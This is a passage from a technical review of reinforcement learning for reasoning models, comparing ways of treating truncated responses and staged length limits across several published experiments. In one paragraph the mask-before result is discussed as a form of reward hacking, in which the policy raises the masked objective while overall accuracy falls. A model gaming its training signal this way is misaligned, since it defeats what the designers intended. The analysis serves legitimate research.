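| Treatment | Use of the long method | Truncated | Right among finished | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failure | 0% | 0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Mask-after | 6.5% | 5.9% | 60.2% | 56.7% |
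| Mask-before | 100% | 90% | 90.0% | 9.0% |

Mask-before compares finished responses only with one another. Long solutions rarely finish, but those that do are usually right, so mask-before reinforces the long method. Mask-after stops just short of the best result under the limit because, once truncation is rare, the remaining pressure to finish is so weak that the long method's occasional successes balance it.

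With the same numbers, masking might be the better choice if the trainer plans to test the model with a far higher limit. Suppose the long method would be right 90% of the time if it always had room to finish. The policy from mask-before would then score 90% and the policy trained on failures 60%. The argument for masking therefore depends on whether the improvement in finished responses carries over to a setting where every response can finish, which He et al. tested.

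### Skywork-OR1's three-way test

He and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation three times: without a mask, with mask-after and with mask-before. All three runs used an 8K response limit, 16 responses per prompt and otherwise identical settings.

| Measure during training | No mask | Mask-after | Mask-before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation ratio | Fell sharply | Between the other two | Rose steadily |
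| Accuracy among finished responses | Fell sharply in the early steps | Fell sharply in the early steps | Kept rising |
| Accuracy over all responses | Rose | Rose | Fell |

Mask-before raised accuracy among finished responses, which is what He and colleagues had wanted from masking. But the policy finished less and less often, and the share of all responses that were right fell, as the conditional objective predicts. Mask-after slowed the fall in response length without reversing it, also as predicted.

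He and colleagues say that the result of mask-before looks to them like a form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The label needs some qualification, because in typical reward hacking the measured reward rises while the quality that the designers care about falls. Here the average reward over all responses fell too, and anyone watching it would have seen the problem. The policy did increase the quantity that the masked update maximises, so the mistake was in choosing that quantity as the training signal.

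They then tested the three models on AIME 2024 with limits of up to 32K tokens, where few responses are truncated. At 32K, all three had the same accuracy, so mask-before's better performance among finished responses in training had not made the model better at reasoning. The model trained without a mask used its tokens more efficiently.

He and colleagues suggest that mask-before may have failed to help because rising truncation left fewer responses to learn from. With groups as small as 16 and 90% of responses truncated, only about half the groups contain the two or more finished responses that mask-before needs for a comparison. Another explanation is that accuracy among finished responses rose partly because the policy stopped finishing its weaker attempts. With 32K tokens, those attempts would finish and their wrong answers would count. The published curves don't separate these explanations.

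The test covers only one model and an 8K limit, a restriction that *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also points out. It is still the most direct comparison of the two variants, because they differ only in which rewards enter the baseline.

### The EasyPPO experiments

Zhou and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same failure with PPO. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 open-ended programming problems, which are graded on a scale rather than as right or wrong. Each batch had 512 responses, 32 for each of 16 problems, and each response was limited to 32,768 tokens. They had first trained the model on 347 solutions from a stronger model, and they trained the critic alone for 30 steps before updating the policy.

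When truncated responses were filtered from both the actor and the critic, the average score of finished responses improved, but the truncation ratio approached 100% and the average score over all responses stayed low. Without any filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the actor gave the highest overall reward and was the most stable of the three, although truncation spiked and the reward dropped near step 160.

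This comparison shows only one run per method, which is too little to rank such unstable treatments reliably. The failure of joint filtering is more credible than the ranking of the other two, because it follows from the derivation, resembles what He and colleagues saw with GRPO, and appeared again in a second task. For that task, Zhou and colleagues trained the base version of the model on mathematics problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Truncation again grew under joint filtering, and scores fell both in training and on AIME 2024.

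In the mathematics runs, actor-only filtering kept pace with unfiltered PPO at first but later collapsed. On the programming task, Zhou and colleagues repeated it with three critic initialisations, and two of the runs collapsed. Restoring some incentive to finish therefore didn't make PPO stable.

They attribute the remaining instability to noise in the critic's training data. On some prompts nearly all responses get similar rewards, while on others the rewards vary widely, partly because some responses are truncated and others aren't. Prompts with widely varying rewards produce larger errors and so dominate the critic's updates, even when its average prediction is good. The full EasyPPO method divides each prompt's weight in the critic's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also updates the critic in four smaller batches, so that an extreme response distorts fewer of the others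 when the software caps the size of an update. With these changes and actor-only filtering, none of three runs on the programming task collapsed.

The next table gives each method's best score on validation problems, on a scale of 0 to 100. Search-R1 is a set of question-answering tasks in which the model runs several searches.

| Method | Programming | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, nothing filtered | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
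| PPO, actor-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

Actor-only filtering alone helped on two tasks and hurt on the third. EasyPPO, which combines actor-only filtering with changes to the critic, did best on all three. Every ablation of the critic changes also kept actor-only filtering, so no run tested the improved critic with truncated responses left in the policy loss. The experiments give good reason to keep truncated responses in the critic's training data, but do not establish whether removing them from the actor's training data is worthwhile.

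### Is masking the absence of pressure?

*Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a blog post by kalomaze, argues forcefully against masking truncated rollouts (responses sampled during training). People who use the finished model don't discard its overlong responses, so a trainer who does is optimising for different conditions from those in which the model will be used. If truncation is undesirable, kalomaze argues, the reward should discourage it. Masking "is the absence of pressure", so it doesn't train the policy to avoid truncation.

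The damage should be greatest on hard problems, since these usually need the longest reasoning and masking removes the longest responses. As evidence, kalomaze cites Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to replicate R1, where rewards rose while test results worsened. But kalomaze concedes that the run has too many confounding factors to prove masking was responsible.

For mask-before, the mathematics fully supports kalomaze's claim. This method creates no pressure to finish, and truncation grew in both sets of experiments. For mask-after, the claim is too strong. A truncated response contributes no gradient of its own, but its reward of zero lowers the group's mean, which gives finished responses more credit. This indirect pressure is weaker than the pressure from scoring truncation as failure, and is 37.5% as strong in the eight-response example.

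kalomaze has a separate complaint about mask-after. The trainer counts truncated responses when computing the baseline and then treats them as if they had never happened. The finished responses are therefore measured against a mean that isn't their own, and kalomaze expects the two biases to interact in unpredictable ways.

The remaining incentive comes from an inconsistency: the baseline includes truncated responses that the policy loss leaves out. Dropping them from the baseline as well gives mask-before, the variant that failed in both experiments. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping them in the baseline for PPO, and their extra term, (m − J) · ∇ log p, exists only because of this mismatch. The other consistent option is to keep truncated responses in both places and score them as failures. kalomaze would accept this, along with a soft length penalty or fine-tuning on shorter solutions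 before reinforcement learning begins.

The interaction between the biases is also more predictable than kalomaze suggests, at least for an average update. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a given baseline, leaving truncated responses out of the policy loss changes the update by at most an amount proportional to the truncation ratio, so masking makes little difference when truncation is rare. But truncation may not stay rare. Under mask-after, the push to finish responses strengthens as truncation increases, while under mask-before nothing opposes the increase.

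A soft length penalty might keep truncation rare enough for the mask to be harmless. kalomaze considers this the best defence of masking, but says that the penalty may be too weak and that many implementations leave it out. verl's documentation describes the mask and the penalty as "somehow overlapping", which kalomaze calls misleading because only the penalty changes the reward.

Under mask-after, however, masking and the *DAPO* penalty do work together. In the eight-response example, adding the penalty raises the sum of the finished responses' advantages from +2.32 to +3.13, although the truncated responses remain masked. The group's mean reward is then −0.625, on a scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so finishing has a positive expected advantage when the chance of being right is above about 19%, rather than 37.5%. Under mask-before, penalising truncated responses would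 have no effect, and the penalty could act only on finished responses inside the interval.

Papers that report "overlong filtering" may therefore be using different objectives. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes the technique as discarding truncated responses without assigning them a reward. Taken literally, this is mask-before, and in the project's experiments it raised the share of overlong responses without any benefit. The formula in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a partial form of mask-after, and there too responses grew faster and settled closer to the limit when more of the truncated ones were masked. A weaker incentive to finish would explain that result. But in *ScienceIDE* (2026), truncation fell from 28.9% to 2.3% in a run with a mask. In a run without one, truncation rose from 29% to 39%, and the run eventually collapsed.

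## Experiments on masking truncated responses

Masking weakens or removes the incentive to finish within the length limit, but it also stops training from penalising sound reasoning that exceeded the limit. Published results conflict on which effect matters more. On AIME 2024, the reported effect of masking ranges from a gain of 6 points to a loss of about 1 point.

### DAPO's six points

The best-known result in favour of masking comes from *DAPO*, which started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and added five techniques to plain GRPO, one after another. Responses were limited to 20,480 tokens in training, and the paper gives no limit for testing. Each score averages 32 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem. The last column of the table comes from later runs in the documentation of verl, the library that hosts the recipe.

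| Configuration | Score in the paper | Later run without masking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | – |
| + masking | 36% | – |
| + higher clipping bound | 38% | – |
| + soft length penalty | 41% | 44% |
| + token-level loss | 42% | 50% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | 52% |

Masking raised the score by 6 points, which is about two more of the 30 problems solved per attempt, and the paper reports that it also made training much more stable. Masking was the first technique added, so the 6 points are its effect on plain GRPO, which suffered from entropy collapse and unstable training. The gain might be smaller in a recipe that already includes the other four techniques.

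According to verl's documentation, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without masking because the soft penalty serves a similar purpose, although the plus signs suggest that masking stayed on in every later row. The 50% is therefore not a result of masking. The step from 38% to 41% may also reflect replacing the mask with the soft penalty rather than using both.

The later runs, by two of the paper's contributors, never used masking, and they scored 2 to 8 points above the corresponding rows. The gains from individual steps also differ greatly between the two sets of runs. Token-level loss adds 1 point in the paper and 6 in the later runs, while dynamic sampling adds 8 in the paper and 2 in the later runs. The 44% run used different hardware and older software, which may explain part of this. Because the gain from the same step can differ by 5 or 6 points between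 sets of runs, a single 6-point gain from masking is weak evidence that masking helps.

### Four limits in AceReason-Nemotron 1.1

The broadest test of masking is in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, from NVIDIA. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's solutions, then trained it on mathematics problems with response limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens in turn. At each limit they compared masking truncated responses with giving them a negative reward, and they evaluated the resulting models with a 32K-token limit.

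Masking helped clearly at 8K and less at 16K. At 24K it made almost no difference, and at 32K the model trained without it did better. The researchers argue that a tight limit cuts off many responses, so negative rewards for them add a lot of noise, which shrinks as the limit rises. At the start of the 8K stage, about 30% of responses were truncated and the average response was a little over 5,000 tokens long, so truncated responses contained nearly half of all tokens. Since the recipe averages the loss over tokens, masking removed nearly half of the training signal by weight, all of it negative.

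Some of that negative signal was probably wrong. Wang and colleagues concluded that a substantial share of the responses scored zero under their 4K limit were incomplete rather than logically flawed.

Each new stage used harder problems as well as a different limit, and it started from the model that the previous stage had trained with masking. The 32K result therefore applies only to switching masking off late in training. A model trained without masking from the beginning might have ended up better or worse.

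The researchers also tested the final stage with 64K tokens. LiveCodeBench is a collection of recent programming-contest problems, and its versions 5 and 6 cover different months.

| Benchmark | 32K test, masked | 32K test, not masked | 64K test, masked | 64K test, not masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
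| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The model trained without masking scores higher in all eight comparisons, but most of the gaps are small. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for an AIME 2024 score with 64 attempts per problem. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point, so chance alone would produce a gap of at least 1.2 points nearly a quarter of the time. This estimate includes only the randomness of testing, and scores would also vary between training runs. All eight comparisons involve the same two trained models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

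The paper attributes the unmasked model's advantage at 32K to more concise responses, which fit within the limit more often. If that were the whole explanation, doubling the test limit should close the gap. On AIME, the gap shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.6 in one comparison and from 1.2 to 0.3 in the other. On LiveCodeBench v6 it stays at about 3 points, so the unmasked model seems to be better there for some other reason, even though training in this stage used only mathematics.

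Masking at 8K gave no benefit in the Skywork-OR1 test by He and colleagues, which also allowed 32K tokens in evaluation. The two teams started from different 7-billion-parameter models, and about 40% of responses in the Skywork-OR1 run were truncated at first, compared with about 30% here. With more truncation, masking should have had more noise to remove, so noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

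### Answers followed by endless text

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the *DLER* team) tested common reinforcement learning techniques one at a time in the same software. For masking, the team trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with response limits of 8K, 16K and 20K tokens. Masking gave substantial gains at 8K and much smaller ones at 20K. The paper plots these results as curves over six benchmarks, but it has no table of scores and does not state the response limit used in evaluation.

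They also checked what the mask removes, using a simple program that searched each truncated response for repeated text, working backwards from where it was cut off. Repetition accounted for a larger share of truncated responses with a 20K limit than with an 8K limit, where more of them were long but still making progress. Masking at 20K therefore mostly removes failures that should receive a low reward, while masking at 8K keeps a good deal of useful reasoning from being penalized.

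Weaker models sometimes stated the right answer and then kept writing aimlessly and repetitively until they reached the length limit. The verifier detected the answer and gave these responses the full reward of 1. Usually every truncated response counts as a failure, so masking has a different effect here.

In the earlier example of eight responses, three were right, two were wrong and three were truncated. If one of the truncated responses had already stated the right answer and gets a reward of 1, the group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and this response gets an advantage of +1.00 instead of −0.77. Training then makes the policy more likely to keep writing after it has answered. With masking, the truncated response's advantage is 0, while the three responses that stopped after a right answer keep +1.00, so training favors stopping.

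After a wrong answer, the mask instead favours continuing to the length limit, because a response that stops gets −1.00 and one that is truncated gets 0. The incentive to stop is still larger overall, provided the trainer computes the baseline from all responses. Responses that state an answer are then right at least as often as the whole group, which also includes responses that never reach an answer.

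When Liu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model without masking, the share of truncated responses that were stuck in repetition rose. With masking, the share fell and stayed low. They conclude that masking helps the model learn when to end a response. That is possible, but the share can also fall because more responses without repetition are truncated. For example, if 40 of 100 truncated responses are repetitive and masking lets another 100 sound responses run over the limit, the share falls from 40% to 20%, although the number of repetitive responses hasn't changed. Masked models did write longer responses than unmasked ones at 20K, so this could explain part of the fall.

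With an 8K limit, they report that masking shortened responses, which they attribute to an incentive to be concise. If truncated responses would otherwise count as failures, masking removes the penalty on them, so it can't create that incentive. It could create one here if many truncated responses had been earning full reward.

Their final recipe, Lite PPO, does not mask truncated responses. It combines token-level loss with advantages that use the group's mean and the batch's standard deviation, and it outperformed both GRPO and their version of DAPO on the base models. They attribute part of the result on the 8-billion-parameter model to dropping the mask, because they say masking usually restricts small models' ability to write long, complex responses. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that models trained with masking wrote longer responses at 20K, and the comparison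 changes too many other things to isolate the mask's effect.

### Masking only some responses

If truncated responses include both unfinished reasoning and loops, a trainer could mask the first kind and penalise the second. Li and colleagues tried this in MicroCoder-GRPO, a method for training models to write code. It masks a response only if

- the response reached the limit,
- the verifier has not judged it incorrect, so it is either right or incomplete,
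- its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, and
- a random draw with probability ρ selects it.

All other truncated responses keep their ordinary advantage.

The repetition test compares neighbouring blocks of 128 tokens, so it detects only loops whose period divides 128, such as 32 or 64 tokens. A loop of 100 tokens is treated as ordinary text because the second block begins at a different point in the cycle. The random draw reduces the effect of this error by leaving some of these loops unmasked.

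Li and colleagues compared no masking, full masking and conditional masking at several rates. Their default setup was Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a response limit of 8K tokens. Accuracy rose quickly to an early peak and then fell with heavy masking, while lighter masking let it rise for longer and peak higher. Conditional masking gave the best final accuracy and was more stable than no masking or full masking. Masking 30% of the qualifying responses lengthened responses about as fast as masking every truncated one. More masking also made the samples for each prompt resemble one another sooner, which leaves fewer differences to learn from.

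These results appear only as training curves. The published scores, from LiveCodeBench v6, are for the complete method, which also chooses the sampling temperature according to how varied the model's outputs are. The baseline is GRPO without a KL penalty and with a higher clipping bound. Both were trained with a 4K limit.

| Model | Baseline, 4K test | Full method, 4K test | Baseline, 8K test | Full method, 8K test |
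|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 20.4% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 35.9% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 38.7% |

Doubling the length limit at test time did not improve the smaller baseline model's score, but it raised the score of the model trained with the full method by 0.7 points. For the larger model, the full method's advantage over the baseline grew from 1.8 to 2.4 points. These results would be expected if masking preserves longer reasoning, though the temperature rule could also have contributed.

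A cruder way of excluding long responses made responses longer instead of shorter. GFPO, a method for shortening responses, samples a group of responses and trains on only some of them. Nohara and colleagues used its simplest version, which keeps the 8 shortest of 16 responses, to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation. Responses grew during training, especially in the later stages, and were longer than in runs with no length control. The researchers suspect that the filter removed long wrong answers, from which the policy would otherwise have learned what to avoid. Masking responses that reach a generation limit can have the same effect.

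The logs at first seemed to show shorter responses because the software computed average length after the filter had discarded the longest half of each group. Logs from a masked run can be misleading in the same way if the trainer computes length or accuracy only from the responses that remain in the loss.

### How the evaluation limit can decide a comparison

Agentica, the project behind the DeepCoder family of open coding models, claims that masking truncated responses lets a model use more tokens in testing than it was allowed in training. The model card for *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview* gives LiveCodeBench v5 scores for the 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder model, which Agentica trained from an R1 distillation with masking and a response limit of 16K tokens, later raised to 32K.

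| Model | 16K test | 32K test | 64K test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, 14B | 50.2% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepCoder, 14B | 45.6% | 57.9% | 60.6% |

The trained model gained 2.7 points between 32K and 64K tokens, while the original gained nothing. Agentica attributes the gain to masking, but the table has no model trained the same way without it. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* disputes this explanation because its model with an unmasked final stage also improved at 64K and stayed ahead of the model with a masked one. But the unmasked model had already gone through three stages with masking, so the result doesn't rule out a lasting benefit from masking in those stages.

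The table shows how much the measured effect of reinforcement learning depends on the evaluation limit. At 16K, training appears to lower the score by 4.6 points, but it appears to raise it by 4.9 points at 32K and by 7.6 at 64K. All three comparisons involve the same two models. The trained model writes longer responses, and the 16K limit cuts off many of them.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, encountered the same problem when comparing GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples many responses from the original model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Chaudhry applied both methods to Qwen3-4B-Base on synthetic counting problems, with a limit of 4,352 tokens in both training and testing. Chaudhry counted truncated responses as wrong and kept them in the GRPO loss, so the study does not test masking. But GRPO again produced longer responses,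 so the comparison resembles one between a masked and an unmasked model.

The length limit hardly matters on test problems like those used in training. After training on problems of mixed difficulty, GRPO scored 78.8% and rejection sampling scored 69.6%. To check this gap, Chaudhry counted every truncated GRPO response as wrong and every truncated rejection-sampling response as right, and GRPO still led by 7.2 points.

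A second test used harder problems with more steps and larger ranges of numbers. On these problems, the length limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO's responses, depending on the run. The next table gives averages over three runs. Its last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show the accuracy among finished responses and what the score would be if every truncated response had finished correctly.

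| Method and training problems | Score | Truncated | Right among finished | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, easy | 25.5% | 10.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% |
| Rejection sampling, mixed | 27.3% | 12.2% | 31.1% | 39.5% |
| GRPO, easy | 33.8% | 26.2% | 45.8% | 60.0% |
| GRPO, mixed | 30.8% | 47.5% | 58.7% | 78.3% |

With mixed training problems, GRPO leads by 3.5 points, but its true lead could be anywhere from −8.7 to +51 points, depending on how the truncated responses would have ended. Chaudhry therefore draws no conclusion from these harder problems.

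The two GRPO rows show how a length limit can reverse a ranking. Training on easy problems gives a higher score than training on mixed problems, 33.8% against 30.8%, but among finished responses, training on mixed problems is ahead by 13 percentage points. Both comparisons are biased. The score penalises the model that writes more, and accuracy among finished responses favours a model that finishes mainly when the problem is easy for it. The upper bounds are also too high, because the models always chose the most probable token in this test. This often produces loops, and a looping response would not have finished under any limit.

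How often a model's responses are truncated can depend on small details of training as well as on how much reasoning the model needs. In Chaudhry's first version of rejection sampling, the software did not train the model on the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and truncation on validation problems rose to 36%. After a correction, the final models exceeded the limit on 2% to 3% of ordinary test problems.

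In one control run, Chaudhry rewarded any response that finished and stated an answer, right or wrong. The run gives an idea of how much a model can gain under a fixed limit without learning to reason better. Accuracy on the ordinary test rose from 42.5% to 60.3% when the model sampled its tokens at random, but fell from 67.3% to 63.7% when it always chose the most probable token. Clearer formatting probably produced some of the gain, and there was only one such run. Still, a masked model that receives less reward for finishing could miss part of this gain and look worse at reasoning than it is.

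### Why the tests disagree

The next table sets out the direct comparisons between masking and no masking.

| Test | Starting model | Training limit | Evaluation limit | Effect of masking on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | 20K | Not given | +6 points |
| He and colleagues | R1 distillation, 7B | 8K | 32K | None |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Fine-tuned Qwen, 7B | 8K | 32K | Clear gain |
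| Same, next stage | Masked 8K model | 16K | 32K | Smaller gain |
| Same, next stage | Masked 16K model | 24K | 32K | Almost none |
| Same, last stage | Masked 24K model | 32K | 32K | −1.2 points |
| Same, last stage | Masked 24K model | 32K | 64K | −0.6 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, two versions | 8K | Not given | Clear gain |
| Same | Same | 20K | Not given | Small gain |

In the NVIDIA tests, the evaluation limit was four times the training limit in the 8K stage and equal to it in the 32K stage. Scoring truncated responses as failures maximises p · a, the share of all responses that finish within the training limit and are correct. If the evaluation limit is the same, the evaluation measures this share, so masking, which optimises a different quantity, can do better only by making the optimisation less noisy. If the evaluation limit is four times the training limit, scoring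 truncated responses as failures has trained the model to write shorter responses than it needs to, and masking avoids some of that.

The ratio of the limits can't be the only cause. It was also four in the Skywork-OR1 test, where masking brought no gain. It was two in both the 16K stage, where masking helped a little, and the 64K test of the final stage, where masking hurt slightly. The kind of response that gets cut off also changes with the limit. A limit of 8K cuts off more reasoning that could still have succeeded, while limits of 20K and above cut off more loops. Under both explanations, masking should help most at tight limits, and no experiment has separated them by training masked and unmasked models at one limit and testing them at many.

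The tests may also use different versions of masking. Read literally, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* describes mask-before, while the formula of Li and colleagues is a partial form of mask-after. The alternatives to masking differ too. Some trainers give every truncated response a failing score, while Liu and colleagues rewarded those that already contained a right answer. A gain over Liu and colleagues' scoring is weak evidence of how masking would compare with failing every truncated response.

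The effect of masking can also depend on how long training lasts. In the runs by Li and colleagues, performance under heavy masking peaked early and then declined, so a researcher would have recommended it only if they had stopped at the peak. Performance followed a similar course with actor-only filtering in Zhou and colleagues' mathematics runs.

The mismatch between rewards and test results that kalomaze cites from Open-R1 could have arisen without masking. *DAPO*, which used no mask in most of its experiments, reports that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, and attributes this to overfitting.

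## Raising the limit during training

With a staged limit, the trainer starts with a low maximum response length and raises it as training goes on. A low limit reduces the computing time used on responses that loop or run much longer than the rest, but it also cuts off reasoning that might have succeeded.

### How a staged limit works

The trainer sets a first limit, often low enough to truncate 30% to 50% of responses at the start, and trains until accuracy stops improving. The trainer then raises the limit and continues training from the same weights, repeating this until the limit reaches a planned maximum.

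Raising the limit changes the rewards for a model's responses even though its weights stay the same. In the earlier example of eight responses, a higher limit would let one truncated response reach the right answer, changing its advantage from negative to positive. Training would then make that line of reasoning more likely instead of less likely.

Raising the limit also weakens the pressure on the model to finish its responses. Suppose response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 5,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 2,000, so that a limit of 8,192 truncates 5.5% of them. If the limit doubles to 16,384 and the standard deviation stays the same, the mean could grow to about 13,200 tokens before 5.5% of responses were truncated again.

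*MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on open models for mathematics, gives two reasons for raising the limit in stages. A low limit saves computation by keeping responses short while the model is still learning quickly. It also teaches the model to be concise before longer reasoning is allowed, because the trainer scores truncated responses as failures. Masking truncated responses in the early stages also saves computation, but does little to teach conciseness. Scoring them as failures saves more, because the model still writes shorter responses when the next stage begins.

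### DeepScaleR

Luo, Tan and colleagues introduced this kind of schedule in February 2025 with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the model that Wang and colleagues later retrained under a 4K limit. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation on about 40,000 competition problems. The limit was 8K tokens at first, 16K from step 1,040 and 24K from step 1,520. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, above the 40.0% of OpenAI's much larger o1-preview.

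The run took 3,800 hours on A100 GPUs and cost about $4,500. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating DeepSeek's procedure directly, with a limit of at least 32K and about 8,000 steps, would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours even for a model this small. That is 18 times as much, but staging accounts for only part of the difference. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *FASTCURL*, put the DeepScaleR run at about 1,750 steps, 4.6 times fewer than the direct replication would need. Each step also took about a quarter of the GPU time. The run probably needed fewer steps largely because the starting model had already learned to reason from R1's outputs. Lower limits can explain the reduced time per step, though it also helped that each batch had 1,024 responses for the first 1,040 steps, instead of the later 2,048.

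It is less clear how much each stage contributed. The model card, Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, lists a rise from 22.9% to 33% at 8K, from 33% to 43% at 16K, and from 38% to 43% at 24K. The second stage can't have ended at 43% if the third began at 38%. Agentica's later card for DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview gives 33%, 38% and 43% for the three stages, so the 43% at 16K is probably a mistake. The starting score of 22.9% also differs from the 28.8% reported elsewhere for the same model. Agentica may have measured it with responses cut off at 8K, in which case some of the apparent progress from stage to stage would come from testing with a higher limit.

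When Agentica first raised the limit, to 16K tokens, it also went from 8 samples per prompt to 16, which makes hard problems more useful for training. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 8 samples has a 34% chance of containing at least one right answer, and a group of 16 has a 56% chance. A jump in accuracy after the increase therefore doesn't measure the effect of the limit alone.

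Agentica's 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder model improved from 54% to 58% on LiveCodeBench over two training stages, which limited responses to 16K and then 32K tokens. Because the run masked truncated responses, staging served more to save computation than to shorten reasoning.

### Staged and fixed limits compared

He et al. ran a cleaner test on the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation. One run kept a limit of 16K throughout, and the other used 8K until step 540 and 16K afterwards. All other settings were the same, including 16 samples per prompt. Both runs levelled off at about 60% on AIME 2024. In the staged run, length and accuracy began to rise as soon as the limit was raised, and the run caught up with the 16K run within about 500 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the staged run saved about 100 hours of training.

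Staging therefore used less compute in this test but did not produce a more accurate model. The test also gave no evidence for the earlier concern that the 8K stage would limit what the model could learn later by scoring sound but unfinished reasoning as a failure.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's predecessor to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, found a larger benefit. It compared three schedules on the same 7-billion-parameter model with identical data: 8K, 16K and 24K in turn, 16K followed by 24K, and 24K from the start. The run that began at 16K was ahead at first, but the run that began at 8K overtook it during its own 16K stage and stayed ahead. Training at 24K from the start took much longer and brought minimal gains.

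The results may disagree partly because of how progress was measured. Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy against GPU-hours, and a run with slower steps completes fewer of them in the same time. With enough steps, their 24K run might have matched the staged run, as the fixed-limit run by He and colleagues did. Both experiments support staging when the amount of compute is fixed. Only Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that staging also produces a better model, and they tested just one run per schedule.

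He and colleagues could also have missed small differences, because they averaged only 8 attempts per problem. Chen and colleagues put the standard error of an AIME 2024 score at 1.8 points with 16 attempts. With 8 it would be about 2.5 points, so two runs that both score 60% could differ in true accuracy by a few points.

### What grows after the limit rises

Chen and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter model through its first two stages. With the limit at 8K, the model had to compress its reasoning, and its accuracy dropped below that of the starting model and took between 1,000 and 2,000 steps to recover. When the limit rose to 16K, the average response grew from 4,000 tokens to about 6,500 within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%, before both levelled off.

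The starting model had scored 55.5%, so the 8K stage brought no gain in accuracy. It produced a model that reasoned about as well in fewer tokens, as He and colleagues' first stage did. Accuracy rose to 62% afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested with a limit of 32K throughout, so a longer test limit can't explain the rise. But they also doubled the number of samples per prompt between the stages, as Agentica did.

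The 16K limit doesn't seem to have stopped the growth, because the average response was 6,500 tokens, well below the limit. If so, raising the limit again should do little by itself, and the third stage supports this. In that stage, Chen and colleagues continued training the 16K model under a 24K limit with several selections of problems.

| Problems used at 24K | Number | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
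|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stage | – | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| All | 49,000 | 63.3% | 51.1% |
| Solved at most 14 times in 16 | 10,000 | 64.4% | 50.8% |
| Solved at most 10 times in 16 | 4,600 | 65.3% | 51.9% |
| Solved at most 6 times in 16 | 2,200 | 65.9% | 52.5% |

The stage added 3.7 points on AIME 2024 when training used only the hardest problems, compared with 1.1 when it used the same problems as before. The model can use the extra tokens on hard problems, which also produce more groups with both right and wrong answers, and the table doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. He et al. similarly drop the problems that the model always solved in the previous stage each time they raise the limit. Much of a later stage's gain may depend on this change of problems.

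### A different rule for each stage

The treatment of truncated responses can also change when the limit is raised. *Nemotron-Cascade* does this when training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with limits of 24K, 32K and 40K tokens. The model had already learned from a stronger model's long solutions, and models trained this way tended to write too much. On AIME problems, 15% to 20% of responses did not finish within 32K tokens.

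The 24K stage is meant to compress these responses. It truncates 30% to 50% of them at the start and around 15% after about 100 steps. The trainer masks truncated responses here, partly to protect long reasoning on hard problems and partly because so many noisy zero rewards could make training unstable. Mask-after still gives the model some incentive to finish, especially when truncation is common, so this stage can shorten responses without penalising the ones that are too long. Under mask-before, truncation could fall only indirectly, for example if shorter responses were also correct more often.

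At 32K, between 5% and 10% of responses are truncated at first, and the trainer now scores them as failures. Because there are so few, the noise harms training less, and the penalty keeps responses within the limit as the model adapts to it. Masking truncated responses under the tight limit and scoring them as failures under the looser one agrees with what *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* found about masking at different limits.

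By the end of the 32K stage, the model solved 99% of the easy AIME problems and 85% of the medium ones, but less than 30% of the hard ones. Its responses were also well short of the 64K evaluation limit. The 40K stage encouraged longer responses, and accuracy on the hard problems rose from 30% to 40%.

Each stage lasted 100 to 200 steps, depending on how soon the truncation ratio reached 10%. According to *Nemotron-Cascade*, starting with compression also made the recipe easier to reuse. The first stage brought models that initially behaved differently to a similar average response length of around 16K tokens on the training problems, after which the same settings worked for all of them. The team applied the recipe to five different 8-billion-parameter checkpoints, and each reached about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps.

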